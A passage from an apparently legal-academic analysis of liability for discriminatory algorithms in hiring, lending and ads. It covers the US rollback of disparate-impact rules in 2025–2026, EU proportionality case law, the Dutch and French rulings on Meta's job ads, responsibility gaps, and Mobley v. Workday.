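Agencies next turned to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private claimants can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. After that, only agencies could enforce the rules against discriminatory effects, as the Department of Housing and Urban Development notes (HUD (2026)), so enforcement ends when an agency repeals its rules. The Justice Department repealed its rules on 10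 December 2025.

Other departments did the same in 2026. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported the Transportation Department's decision in June. The Education Department followed on 23 July with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The department argued that fear of federal enforcement had led schools to resort to racial balancing, while 60 civil rights and education groups said the change had "no basis in law or morality". The health department removed its provisions a day later, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

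The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on employment on 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair. It concluded that the disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC had applied them, and that the Uniform Guidelines' validation rules were unlawful.

The EEOC has since planned to rescind the Guidelines, and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. On 28 October, EEOC commissioners voted to withdraw 2012 guidance on the use of criminal records in hiring. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires job-related selection. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*,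 that change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical effect on private employers.

The FTC announced on 7 August that it would no longer bring any disparate impact claims. It had used them against lenders, including car dealers. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the agency also modified three past settlements. In its statement, the FTC criticizes both the theory and the evidence used in such cases. It calls the four-fifths rule suspect and objects to inferring race from surnames and addresses because error rates are high for minorities. These inferences do have weaknesses, as the earlier lending example showed, but auditors of most loans have no better method.

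### Credit and housing

Federal credit regulators are now unlikely to act against the lender that refuses most of group B. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognized discrimination claims based on effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed them in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July, on the ground that the Act forbids only intentional discrimination.

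The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, has asked a federal court in Washington to set the rule aside. In its complaint, NFHA (2026) says that the change contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts. The other plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software for testing models for discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the bureau because the Act lacks the wording about effects that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

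The Fair Housing Act also protects people seeking home loans, because it covers the financing of homes as well as sales and rentals. In January, HUD (2026) proposed to repeal its 2013 disparate impact rule, and the proposal was still pending in August. NLIHC, a housing advocacy group, explains that HUD would not replace the rule and would leave the test to the courts. Repeal would not abolish disparate impact claims under the Act, because the Supreme Court accepted them in *Inclusive Communities*.

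| Field | Federal agencies' position in late 2026 | Can private claimants sue over effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | The EEOC no longer pursues such claims | Yes, under the 1991 Act |
| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Regulation B no longer recognizes such claims | In dispute |
| Housing, including home loans (Fair Housing Act) | HUD has proposed to repeal its rule | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
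| Federally funded programmes (Title VI) | Several departments have repealed their rules | No, since 2001 |

### Disparate impact as a way to expose intent

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact is constitutional only as a tool for exposing practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On this view, the circumstances would have to support a strong inference of intent, though a claimant would not have to prove what anyone was thinking.

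This reading has some support. The Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it read part of the Voting Rights Act as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination, although Congress had written that provision to cover discriminatory results. Burrows objects that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, and that this is very different from a neutral hiring rule.

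*Griggs* is harder for the Office to explain, because the justices accepted the finding that Duke Power had no intention to discriminate and still ruled against it. The Office points out that the company had segregated its jobs and added a new test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be a fair account of the company.

The 1991 Act is further evidence against this reading. Its three steps make no reference to intent. Another part of the Act allows damages for intentional discrimination but excludes practices that are unlawful only because of their disparate impact, so Congress evidently saw the two as different wrongs. Even Scalia, whose phrase "smoke out" the Office borrows, doubted in *Ricci* that Title VII fitted this description, because it gives employers no good-faith defence.

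If courts adopted the Office's reading anyway, most discrimination by optimizing systems would escape liability. The call centre withheld group membership from its model and chose a sensible target, and its managers never thought about B. A large disparity would not suggest that they wanted one, because a model trained only to predict retention can easily produce it.

The managers' refusal to change the model could still count against them, as it could in a disparate treatment case. The Office accepts that rejecting an equally good alternative can support a strong inference that the managers kept the original partly because of its effects. This inference is about the managers' purpose, so it does not matter that the software has no purpose.

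This route to liability is narrow. Managers who never commission an audit may never have an alternative to refuse, so the rule would give them a reason to avoid audits. Replacing a model nearly always costs something, and managers could say they refused because of the cost. They could also say that their lawyers had warned them against changing a model for racial reasons, and the Office's own opinion would make that claim believable.

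The two readings also treat a careless employer differently. Under the traditional test, an employer that doesn't adopt a suitable alternative loses, whatever its reason. Under the Office's test, the refusal matters only as evidence of motive, and laziness is not a discriminatory motive. The traditional test is therefore closer to Moreau's view of indirect discrimination as a form of negligence.

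### What the opinion leaves to courts, claimants and states

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch, and federal agencies generally follow its opinions, but courts do not have to. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes lawyers and economists who warn that the opinion cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Some expect the administration to use it as the basis for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

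Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would not remove liability either. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the claim and the defence are in the statute, while the Guidelines supplied an accepted method of proving the defence. Without them, an employer would still have to justify a model with a disparate impact but would be less certain what evidence a court would accept.

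The opinion also does not extend to age discrimination. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims by older workers in 2005, and the Office says these claims do not raise the same constitutional problems as claims about race. An employer whose language model favours younger applicants therefore cannot rely on the opinion, although age discrimination law lets employers defend a practice based on a reasonable factor other than age.

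Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New York has amended its human rights law to cover neutral employment practices with discriminatory effects, and also lets employees win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. NFHA (2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections.

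National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that employers could also raise the Office's constitutional arguments against state disparate impact laws, though it is unclear how receptive courts would be. The 2025 executive order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides such state laws.

Meanwhile, employers have less reason to look for disparities. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits of pay, promotion and hiring in recent years. An employer that stops checking can still face private claims, and it may learn of disparities its model has caused only when a claimant's expert describes them in court.

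## The EU test of effects: indirect discrimination and proportionality

European law gives organisations more reason to check their models than American law now does, because once a claimant has shown a disparity, the organisation has to prove nearly everything else.

The EU's equal treatment directives define indirect discrimination in almost the same words for each protected characteristic. As in the race directive quoted earlier, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.

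A "provision, criterion or practice" could be one feature, the score an applicant needs, or a whole model. The EU has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a British law that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77 per cent of men and 69 per cent of women qualified. The CJEU doubted that this gap was large enough by itself to suggest sex discrimination, but said that even a smaller one could do so if it persisted for years.

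The directives cover discrimination by race and sex in employment and in services such as lending. They cover discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment, so a disabled person turned down by a bank has to rely on national law.

### How the burden of proof shifts

A rejected applicant rarely knows how a company's software works, so the directives require her only to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) describes two ways for the company to rebut that presumption. It can dispute the disparity, for instance by examining how the supposedly advantaged group fared, or accept the disparity and justify the rule.

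An opaque system can make a claimant's initial case easier to establish. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements that its staff could not understand, and men earned nearly 7 per cent more than women on average. The CJEU held that when a pay system is completely opaque, a difference in average pay across a fairly large number of workers is enough to require the employer to prove that the system is not discriminatory. A score from a complicated model is opaque in much the same way.

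The Danish women still needed the pay figures, and claimants have no general right to demand them. Galina Meister, a software engineer born in Russia, applied twice to a German company that rejected her without an interview. She wanted to know whom it had hired. The CJEU held in 2012 that the company didn't have to tell her, but that a court could treat a refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

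### The steps of the proportionality test

The modern test of justification comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986). A German department store gave part-time workers a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years out of 20. Karin Weber von Hartz did not qualify because she had worked there full time for only 11 years before going part time. Most part-time workers were women. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse shifts in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. The CJEU held that the rule was lawful only if it met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and was suitable and necessary for meeting that need. It left the German court to decide whether the rule met these conditions.

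In *CHEZ* (2015), the case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district, the company legitimately aimed to prevent theft and record consumption accurately. But it had treated tampering in the district as common knowledge. The CJEU said the company had to prove how much tampering took place and why a serious risk remained. A lender would similarly need evidence of defaults in South, not just a belief that people there are unreliable.

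The rule must also be *suitable*, meaning that it serves the aim. Hanging meters six metres up probably makes them harder to tamper with, so CHEZ had little difficulty meeting this requirement.

*Necessity* concerns whether the organisation could solve its problem in a less harmful way. Other Bulgarian electricity companies had apparently stopped mounting meters high up and used different methods to prevent tampering. In *Kalliri* (2017), the CJEU applied the same step to a Greek rule that police recruits of both sexes had to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The rule was meant to ensure that officers were physically capable, but the CJEU pointed out that some police work needs little strength, and that a test of physical ability would measure strength better than height does where it matters. Much the same objection applies to a model that relies on a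 remote proxy when its developer could measure the relevant quality directly.

Even if no other measure would work as well, a court may still have to *balance* the harm against the aim. The CJEU told the Bulgarian court to consider that the meters stigmatized a whole district, including people who had never tampered with a meter, and made it very hard for residents to check their consumption. It thought these disadvantages appeared disproportionate. The test in *Bilka* has no separate balancing step, and courts do not always reach one.

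*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) describes the whole test as strict scrutiny, in which the organisation must prove that it had no other means and caused as little harm as possible.

### Whether accuracy or profit is enough

A bank wants accurate predictions so that its loans are repaid. Accuracy is a means to that aim, and a court has to look at the aim itself. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) accepts the protection of loan repayments as a legitimate aim, and closely links the assessment of the aim to the choice of what the model predicts. For example, the American hospital software predicted costs accurately, but a European hospital that used it to find the sickest patients would be pursuing a good aim with an unsuitable model.

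Legal scholars disagree about how often accuracy will justify a disparity. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) cites the view that most indirect discrimination by machine learning would pass the CJEU's test, but gives two reasons for doubt. If the records measure the outcome badly for one group, a model can match the records well and still predict the actual outcome badly. A model may also become less accurate after deployment, when applicants differ from those in its test data. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) adds that a company will find it quite hard to justify a disparity that results from biased data or a badly chosen target or feature.

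These views are compatible. A model that predicts a sound target equally well for everyone has a good chance of passing, while the hospital software does not. But the optimistic view gives too little weight to necessity, because even an accurate model may have an equally accurate but less harmful alternative.

In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about Irish civil servants who had shared jobs, the CJEU held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely on the ground that avoiding it would cost more. A company therefore has to identify a business need beyond saving money. This distinction is hard to apply to a lender, since protecting repayments and saving money are nearly the same thing. A court might instead ask whether the lender could still run a sound business without the rule.

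No case establishes how much accuracy a company must give up. Suppose a European employer faced the call centre's choice between two models, and the alternative halved the gap between the groups but lowered retention by one point. Both models would serve the employer's aim of reducing turnover, so it would struggle to show that the original is necessary. If the alternative lowered retention by 15 points instead, the original would probably pass the necessity test, and the result would depend on whether the court also weighed the benefit against the harm to B.

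The search for alternatives extends beyond other models. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* warns that finding a less discriminatory algorithm should not replace the search for less discriminatory practices, which may mean not using an algorithm. The call centre could, for example, find out why members of B leave.

### The two lenders

In both versions of the lending example, an applicant from B could easily raise a presumption of discrimination if she knew the lender's rule. A census would show that refusing everyone in South affects 89 per cent of B and 18 per cent of A. The lender would then have to justify the rule, and the two versions would differ at that stage.

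In the group version, district predicts repayment only because it reveals group membership. *Bilka* required the employer's reasons to be "unrelated to any discrimination on grounds of sex". If group B has a particular ethnic origin, the lender may not refuse its members because they are worse risks on average, even if that is accurate. A court would have good reason to reject the same generalization when the lender applies it through postal addresses. The lender could reply that its rule increases repayments and that the directive's wording requires nothing more, but that reading would let companies use a proxy to discriminate in ways the law forbids them to do openly.

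In the district version, South has a higher default rate in both groups because a large employer there is cutting jobs, so the rule is suitable for a reason that has nothing to do with group membership. It may still be unnecessary. Suppose that 40 per cent of South's residents in each group work for that employer and repay at 73 per cent, while the rest repay at 88 per cent. The average is still 82 per cent, but the lender could now ask applicants where they work:

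| Rule (district version) | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone in South | 82% | 11% | $4,000 |
| Refuse only those who work for the employer | 93% | 64% | $5,800, less the cost of asking |
| Refuse nobody | 100% | 100% | $1,000 |

If asking is cheap, the present rule fails the necessity step, and changing it would make the lender richer.

If the lender cannot find out where people work, the decision is harder. Lending to everyone would cost it three-quarters of its profit, and a court would be unlikely to demand that. But the lender would still have to explain why it could not offer smaller loans in South, or charge more for loans there. If it earned $19 from each repaid loan in South instead of $15, it would make an average of about 28 cents per loan, as long as the higher price did not cause more defaults. The higher price would still disadvantage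 borrowers in South, but less than refusing them would.

A lender that charges more can also justify part of a disparity. In *Enderby* (1993), a British health authority paid pharmacists more than speech therapists, most of whom were women, and said it needed the higher pay to attract pharmacists. The CJEU held that if this need explained only part of the difference in pay, it justified only that part. In the mixed version of the lending example, where half of the seven-point gap in repayment between districts remains within each group, the lender might similarly be able to charge for 3.5 points of extra risk but not for seven.

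A lender that has chosen not to know its applicants' race would have trouble with all of this, because it cannot show which version is true. Not knowing helps a lender in an American disparate treatment case, but it could cause the lender to lose under the EU test.

### Comparison with business necessity

The American defence has fewer steps, and the claimant has to prove more:

| | US business necessity (employment) | EU objective justification |
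|---|---|---|
| What the claimant shows at the start | A particular practice causes a disparity | Facts from which a court may presume indirect discrimination |
| What the organisation must prove | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |
| Who proves whether a better alternative exists | The claimant | The organisation |
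| Whether the court weighs harm against benefit | Not as a separate step | Sometimes, as in *CHEZ* |

The burden of proof on alternatives probably matters most for machine learning, because a developer can compare versions of a model far more easily than a rejected applicant can. In the EU, a company that never compared alternatives will find it hard to prove that it needed the model it chose. But no company can rule out every possible model, so a court is likely to focus on alternatives that the claimant or an expert suggests.

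The European necessity test is also stricter than the standard the US Office of Legal Counsel now proposes, though the difference is smaller if American courts keep to the stricter reading of *Griggs*. The balancing step has no clear American counterpart. If a model prevents one resignation a year but shuts hundreds of members of B out of jobs, a European court could reject it solely because the harm is out of proportion to the benefit, even if nobody can find an alternative.

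American claimants have one advantage in that they can usually demand the employer's records once a judge lets a case proceed, while Meister could only ask the court to draw conclusions from the company's silence.

In both systems, correcting a disparity can mean treating people differently by race or sex. According to *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), the technical remedies that researchers propose often depart from the principle of equal treatment. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body that rules on discrimination complaints, took a more permissive view in a 2023 decision analysed in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025). The dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged users with darker skin, and asked the Institute about it. The Institute found the suspicion justified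 and concluded that Breeze was both allowed and obliged to adjust the algorithm. An American employer in the position of the city of New Haven, which threw out its firefighters' exam results, could not count on the same answer.

### Two rulings on Facebook's job ads

In 2025 two national equality bodies applied the test of effects to the way Facebook distributes job ads. Both relied on experiments by the campaign group Global Witness. Global Witness took real vacancies from the website Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer for the Dutch complainants explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

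The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February that the way Meta's algorithm displayed job ads on Facebook was indirect gender discrimination. Men made up 90.9 per cent of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6 per cent of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, report in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the Institute treated the display of job ads as a service, which brought it under Dutch equal treatment law. They also report that the Institute held that the experiments raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut.

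The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralize it, and that Meta had not shown that it did so. This duty covers more than whether one audience was skewed, because a company could breach it just by failing to monitor. The Institute's reasoning resembles Moreau's view of indirect discrimination as negligence.

The Institute was concerned with what Facebook's own system does after an advertiser has asked to reach everyone. Meta's public defence, that advertisers cannot target job ads by gender, concerns only what advertisers choose.

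France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), which does not name the platform, reports that women made up 94 per cent of the audience for an ad for a job in early childhood care, and men 85 per cent of the audience for an ad for a job as a pilot. Both sexes lost chances to apply, and women may have lost more if the jobs they did not see were better paid. A platform could therefore show men and women the same number of job ads and still put both at a disadvantage.

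The French authority called this indirect discrimination, but its wording suggests something closer to direct discrimination. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. If a court found that the algorithm uses gender itself to decide who sees a job ad, the claim could become one of direct discrimination, and Meta could no longer rely on the general defence of objective justification.

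Against an indirect discrimination claim, Meta could argue that it aims to show people ads that interest them, which benefits users and advertisers. That aim is probably legitimate, and predicting clicks is a suitable way to pursue it. Meta would find it harder to prove necessity. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System for ads about housing, jobs and credit to settle an American case about housing ads. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the system compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone the advertiser wanted to reach. If too many are men, it changes the bidding to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. Meta would have to explain why it could not do the same in Europe. It might argue that the system makes ads less relevant or more expensive, and a court would have to weigh that loss against people's chances of hearing about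 work.

Neither ruling binds Meta as a court judgment would. The Dutch Institute issues opinions, which Dutch courts take into account. The Défenseur des droits recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and report back within three months. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur des droits can order it to act by a deadline, and then publish a special report naming it. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The Dutch complainants said they were considering their next steps and were open to working with Meta on a fairer system.

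### Hidden disparities and missing data

Global Witness could test Facebook because anyone can buy an ad and Facebook tells advertisers the sex of their audience. Few systems are so easy to examine. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The customer cannot see why it refused her or whether it refuses more women than men, and the bank may not know either. Trade secrets and the complexity of the model make it even harder to find out.

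Most people who experience discrimination never make a formal complaint. In a French survey reported by the Défenseur des droits, only 4 per cent of those who said they had faced discrimination while looking for work had gone to a lawyer, an association, the authority itself, the police or a court. One victim in five had not realized at the time that it was discrimination. That share is likely to be higher when an algorithm discriminates, because nobody makes a revealing remark.

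Organisations can bring some of the cases that individuals cannot. A French law of April 2025 made it easier for associations to bring group actions, and France's highest civil court has confirmed that the shared burden of proof applies to these actions. Equality bodies can also demand information from companies. After the French data protection authority alerted the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, to a platform that pays people for small online tasks, the Défenseur commissioned researchers to analyse the platform's algorithms. These measures work only if someone suspects a problem and the authority has enough staff to investigate.

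Getting data on group membership is a separate obstacle. EU data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnic origin, religion and health much more than data about sex or age, though the AI Act allows some use of the more restricted data to detect bias. Sex discrimination is therefore easier to prove than ethnic discrimination, even when the disparities are equally large. Neighbourhood statistics can fill part of the gap, as they would for the applicant from South.

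Zuiderveen Borgesius also criticizes the test for being vague. Whether a justification succeeds depends on all the circumstances, so neither a company nor a claimant can be sure in advance what the law requires. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* points out that the answer also depends on how national courts interpret the test, which makes it hard to turn into code. But a precise rule could be evaded. The bank that disguised its redlining by approving equal numbers in each area would pass any fixed limit on disparities, but a judge who can ask why the bank needed such an odd rule might catch the discrimination.

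### Groups that match no protected characteristic

Some unfair treatment falls outside the test, however strong the evidence. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes Dutch insurers that charged customers more for car insurance if their flat number included a letter, such as 4A. An online shop might likewise charge customers more for using a particular web browser if people who use that browser pay less attention to prices.

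A group that an algorithm creates can overlap with a protected one. In one example, 90 per cent of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A company that treated this group worse could face a claim of indirect discrimination. But if a company charges more to people whose flat number includes a letter, and those people are no more likely than anyone else to belong to a protected group, they have no claim under the EU directives, even if the surcharge has no sensible explanation.

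The CJEU has refused to add to the list of protected characteristics. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder said his local authority had dismissed him for being obese. The CJEU held that EU law does not prohibit discrimination based on obesity as such, though obesity can count as a disability if it causes a lasting limitation that hinders someone at work.

Lawmakers could adopt an open list of protected grounds, like that of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights also accepts claims about effects, unless the rule has an "objective and reasonable" justification. An open list would give the tenant of flat 4A something to argue. It could also make companies defend almost every distinction they draw, and judges would have to decide which of them matter. A person who pays slightly more because of their browser is wronged much less than someone employers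 reject because of race. Some lawyers would rather leave cases like the browser one to consumer law.

French law takes a middle course, with a long but closed list of protected grounds that includes place of residence, bank location and vulnerability caused by a person's economic situation. The Défenseur des droits found that the online task platform discriminated in recruitment by nationality, residence and bank location. It also found a risk of indirect discrimination against economically vulnerable workers, who could lose points, and therefore income, under an opaque rating system. Under a list like this, people in South could challenge the lender for refusing them because of where they live, without proving anything about group B. The 200 members of A who live there could complain too.

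## Who answers: developer, vendor or deployer

In most of the examples so far, one organisation built the model, chose its target and used it, but in practice different companies often do these things. Suppose the American call centre bought its model. A developer trained it to predict which workers stay for a year, a vendor added it to a package of recruitment software, and the call centre bought the package and set the score that applicants need. As before, the model recommends 60 per cent of applicants from group A and 42 per cent from group B.

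### Four ways of answering for a harm

Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it, being to blame for it, owing compensation for it, or having to fix whatever produced it. If a careful delivery driver skids on unexpected ice and knocks down a garden wall, he has caused the damage but nobody is to blame, his employer may have to pay, and the council has to grit the road.

The same thing can happen with software, for example if a vendor tells its customers that it tested a model for bias when it tested only the model's accuracy.

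| Sense of "responsible" | Who it fits in the example |
|---|---|
| Caused the disparity | All three, since each made a choice that contributed to it |
| Is to blame | Mainly the vendor, for a false assurance |
| Owes compensation | The call centre, which rejected the applicants, and perhaps the vendor |
| Has to fix it | The developer can retrain the model, and the call centre can stop using it |

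If the vendor had reported the disparity and the call centre had ignored the report, most of the blame would move to the call centre, though the developer would still be the only company able to retrain the model.

### The responsibility gap

If a kettle gives someone a shock, we can blame the manufacturer for bad wiring or the owner for misuse. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this way of assigning blame breaks down when machines learn their own rules. Applied to the call centre, the argument runs:

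1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what produced it and could have foreseen it.
2. A rule that the computer derived from data produced the rejections.
3. Nobody at any of the three companies wrote that rule, or could predict its effects well enough to control them.
4. It makes no sense to blame the model.

It follows that nobody is to blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers had warned that it might act unpredictably, its commander had not ordered the attack, and nobody could punish the aircraft because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths.

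The third premise is weaker for hiring and lending than it looks. The lender in the earlier example could not have foreseen that its model would use mobile networks, but it could have foreseen that the model might refuse far more members of B, because researchers had already found such disparities in ordinary commercial systems. Being unable to foresee how the model would do this does not excuse the lender, just as being unable to foresee whom the bricks will hit does not excuse someone who drops them off a roof.

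Anyone can test the effects of a learned rule without understanding the rule itself. With group labels, the vendor could have counted how many people the model recommended from each group. A company that could easily have made this check and didn't is negligent, even if no engineer can explain the model's scores.

People also choose the objective before training begins. The developer of the hospital software had some excuse for choosing future cost as the target, since the whole industry did the same, but a company that made that choice today would have less of one.

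Discrimination can still occur with no one clearly to blame. Suppose all three companies test the model carefully and find no discrimination. Then a bus route closes, which makes commuting harder for members of B, and more of them resign. The model updates itself on the latest resignations and starts to give members of B lower scores. Until the next test, it is hard to name anyone who has done wrong.

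But the argument concerns only blame, and the law can require compensation from a company that is not to blame. Employers have long had to pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work, even when they chose and supervised those staff carefully. A common justification is that whoever profits from an activity should pay for the harm it causes. Making the company pay also gives it a reason to look for precautions that a court would not think to require. Some people object that this is unfair to a company that did nothing wrong, but if the company doesn't pay, the loss falls on the rejected applicants, who are also blameless.

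The American and European tests of effects come close to liability without fault, except that an organisation can escape by justifying its practice.

### Objective standards for systems without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards when a law depends on a state of mind. A court could presume that a system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or ask whether its conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design and use the system would be liable. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

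Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but the principle applies to hiring too. If a recruiter rejects applicants because they are old, the employer is liable for disparate treatment. If the employer replaces the recruiter with a language model that prefers younger applicants to the same degree, the employer is no longer liable for disparate treatment under the usual test of intent, though the applicants are no better off.

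Presuming intent would go too far in discrimination law, because it would erase *Feeney*'s distinction between foreseeing a disparity and intending it. A well-designed skills test that foreseeably produces a disparity could become unlawful if a computer marked it, because business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination.

Under a standard of reasonable care, a court would ask whether the companies tested for disparities, compared alternatives and acted on what they found. A company could then defend a disparity that it could not reasonably have reduced.

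### The vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of whether a vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard as a contractor. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

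Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage she had to assume Mobley's allegations were true.

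Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and did not claim that Workday recruits people. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function of theirs to it, and that rejecting applicants is such a function. She cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on Los Angeles pensions, in which the justices warned that employers cannot avoid their duties by delegating discriminatory programmes.

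Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

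The gap she describes differs from the one Matthias described. In the hypothetical case, someone is clearly to blame, and the danger is that the guilty party would escape legal liability.

The theory does not cover a vendor whose software has no part in deciding whom to reject. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the company that sold the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others, rather than only applying criteria an employer has set. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job. If the law did, she argued, employers could hand their decisions to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse.

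The EEOC supported direct liability for vendors in a brief that Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls novel. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the brief relied on EEOC guidance about software and hiring, and that this guidance no longer exists.

### Why the intentional claims failed

Lin let Mobley's claims about unequal effects proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because she found no specific facts in the complaint to suggest that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the tools' effects, but under the precedents that bind Lin's court, awareness of a policy's effects is not enough to show intent. Swisher explains the dismissal by remarking that an algorithm has no intent, but Lin's reason concerned the company's intent.

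Claims of intentional discrimination through software would seem to fail automatically under Swisher's explanation, but under Lin's they can succeed if a claimant finds evidence about the people behind the software. Lin allowed Mobley to ask to restore his intentional discrimination claims if Workday's documents reveal an intention to discriminate.

She also accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have identified Mobley as Black and over 40 from his résumé, which listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his 1995 graduation.

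### One lawsuit for many applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a *collective action*, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one lawsuit. Four other applicants over 40 had described the same experience as Mobley. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

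The standard at this stage is low, and the main consequence was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. Lin held that the applicants had enough in common because Mobley had identified a single policy, Workday's use of its recommendation system. The question of whether that system disadvantages older people has the same answer for every applicant, even if their qualifications differed.

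Workday argued that it does not recommend candidates. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that a "low" score could count as denying a recommendation, even if a human made the final decision.

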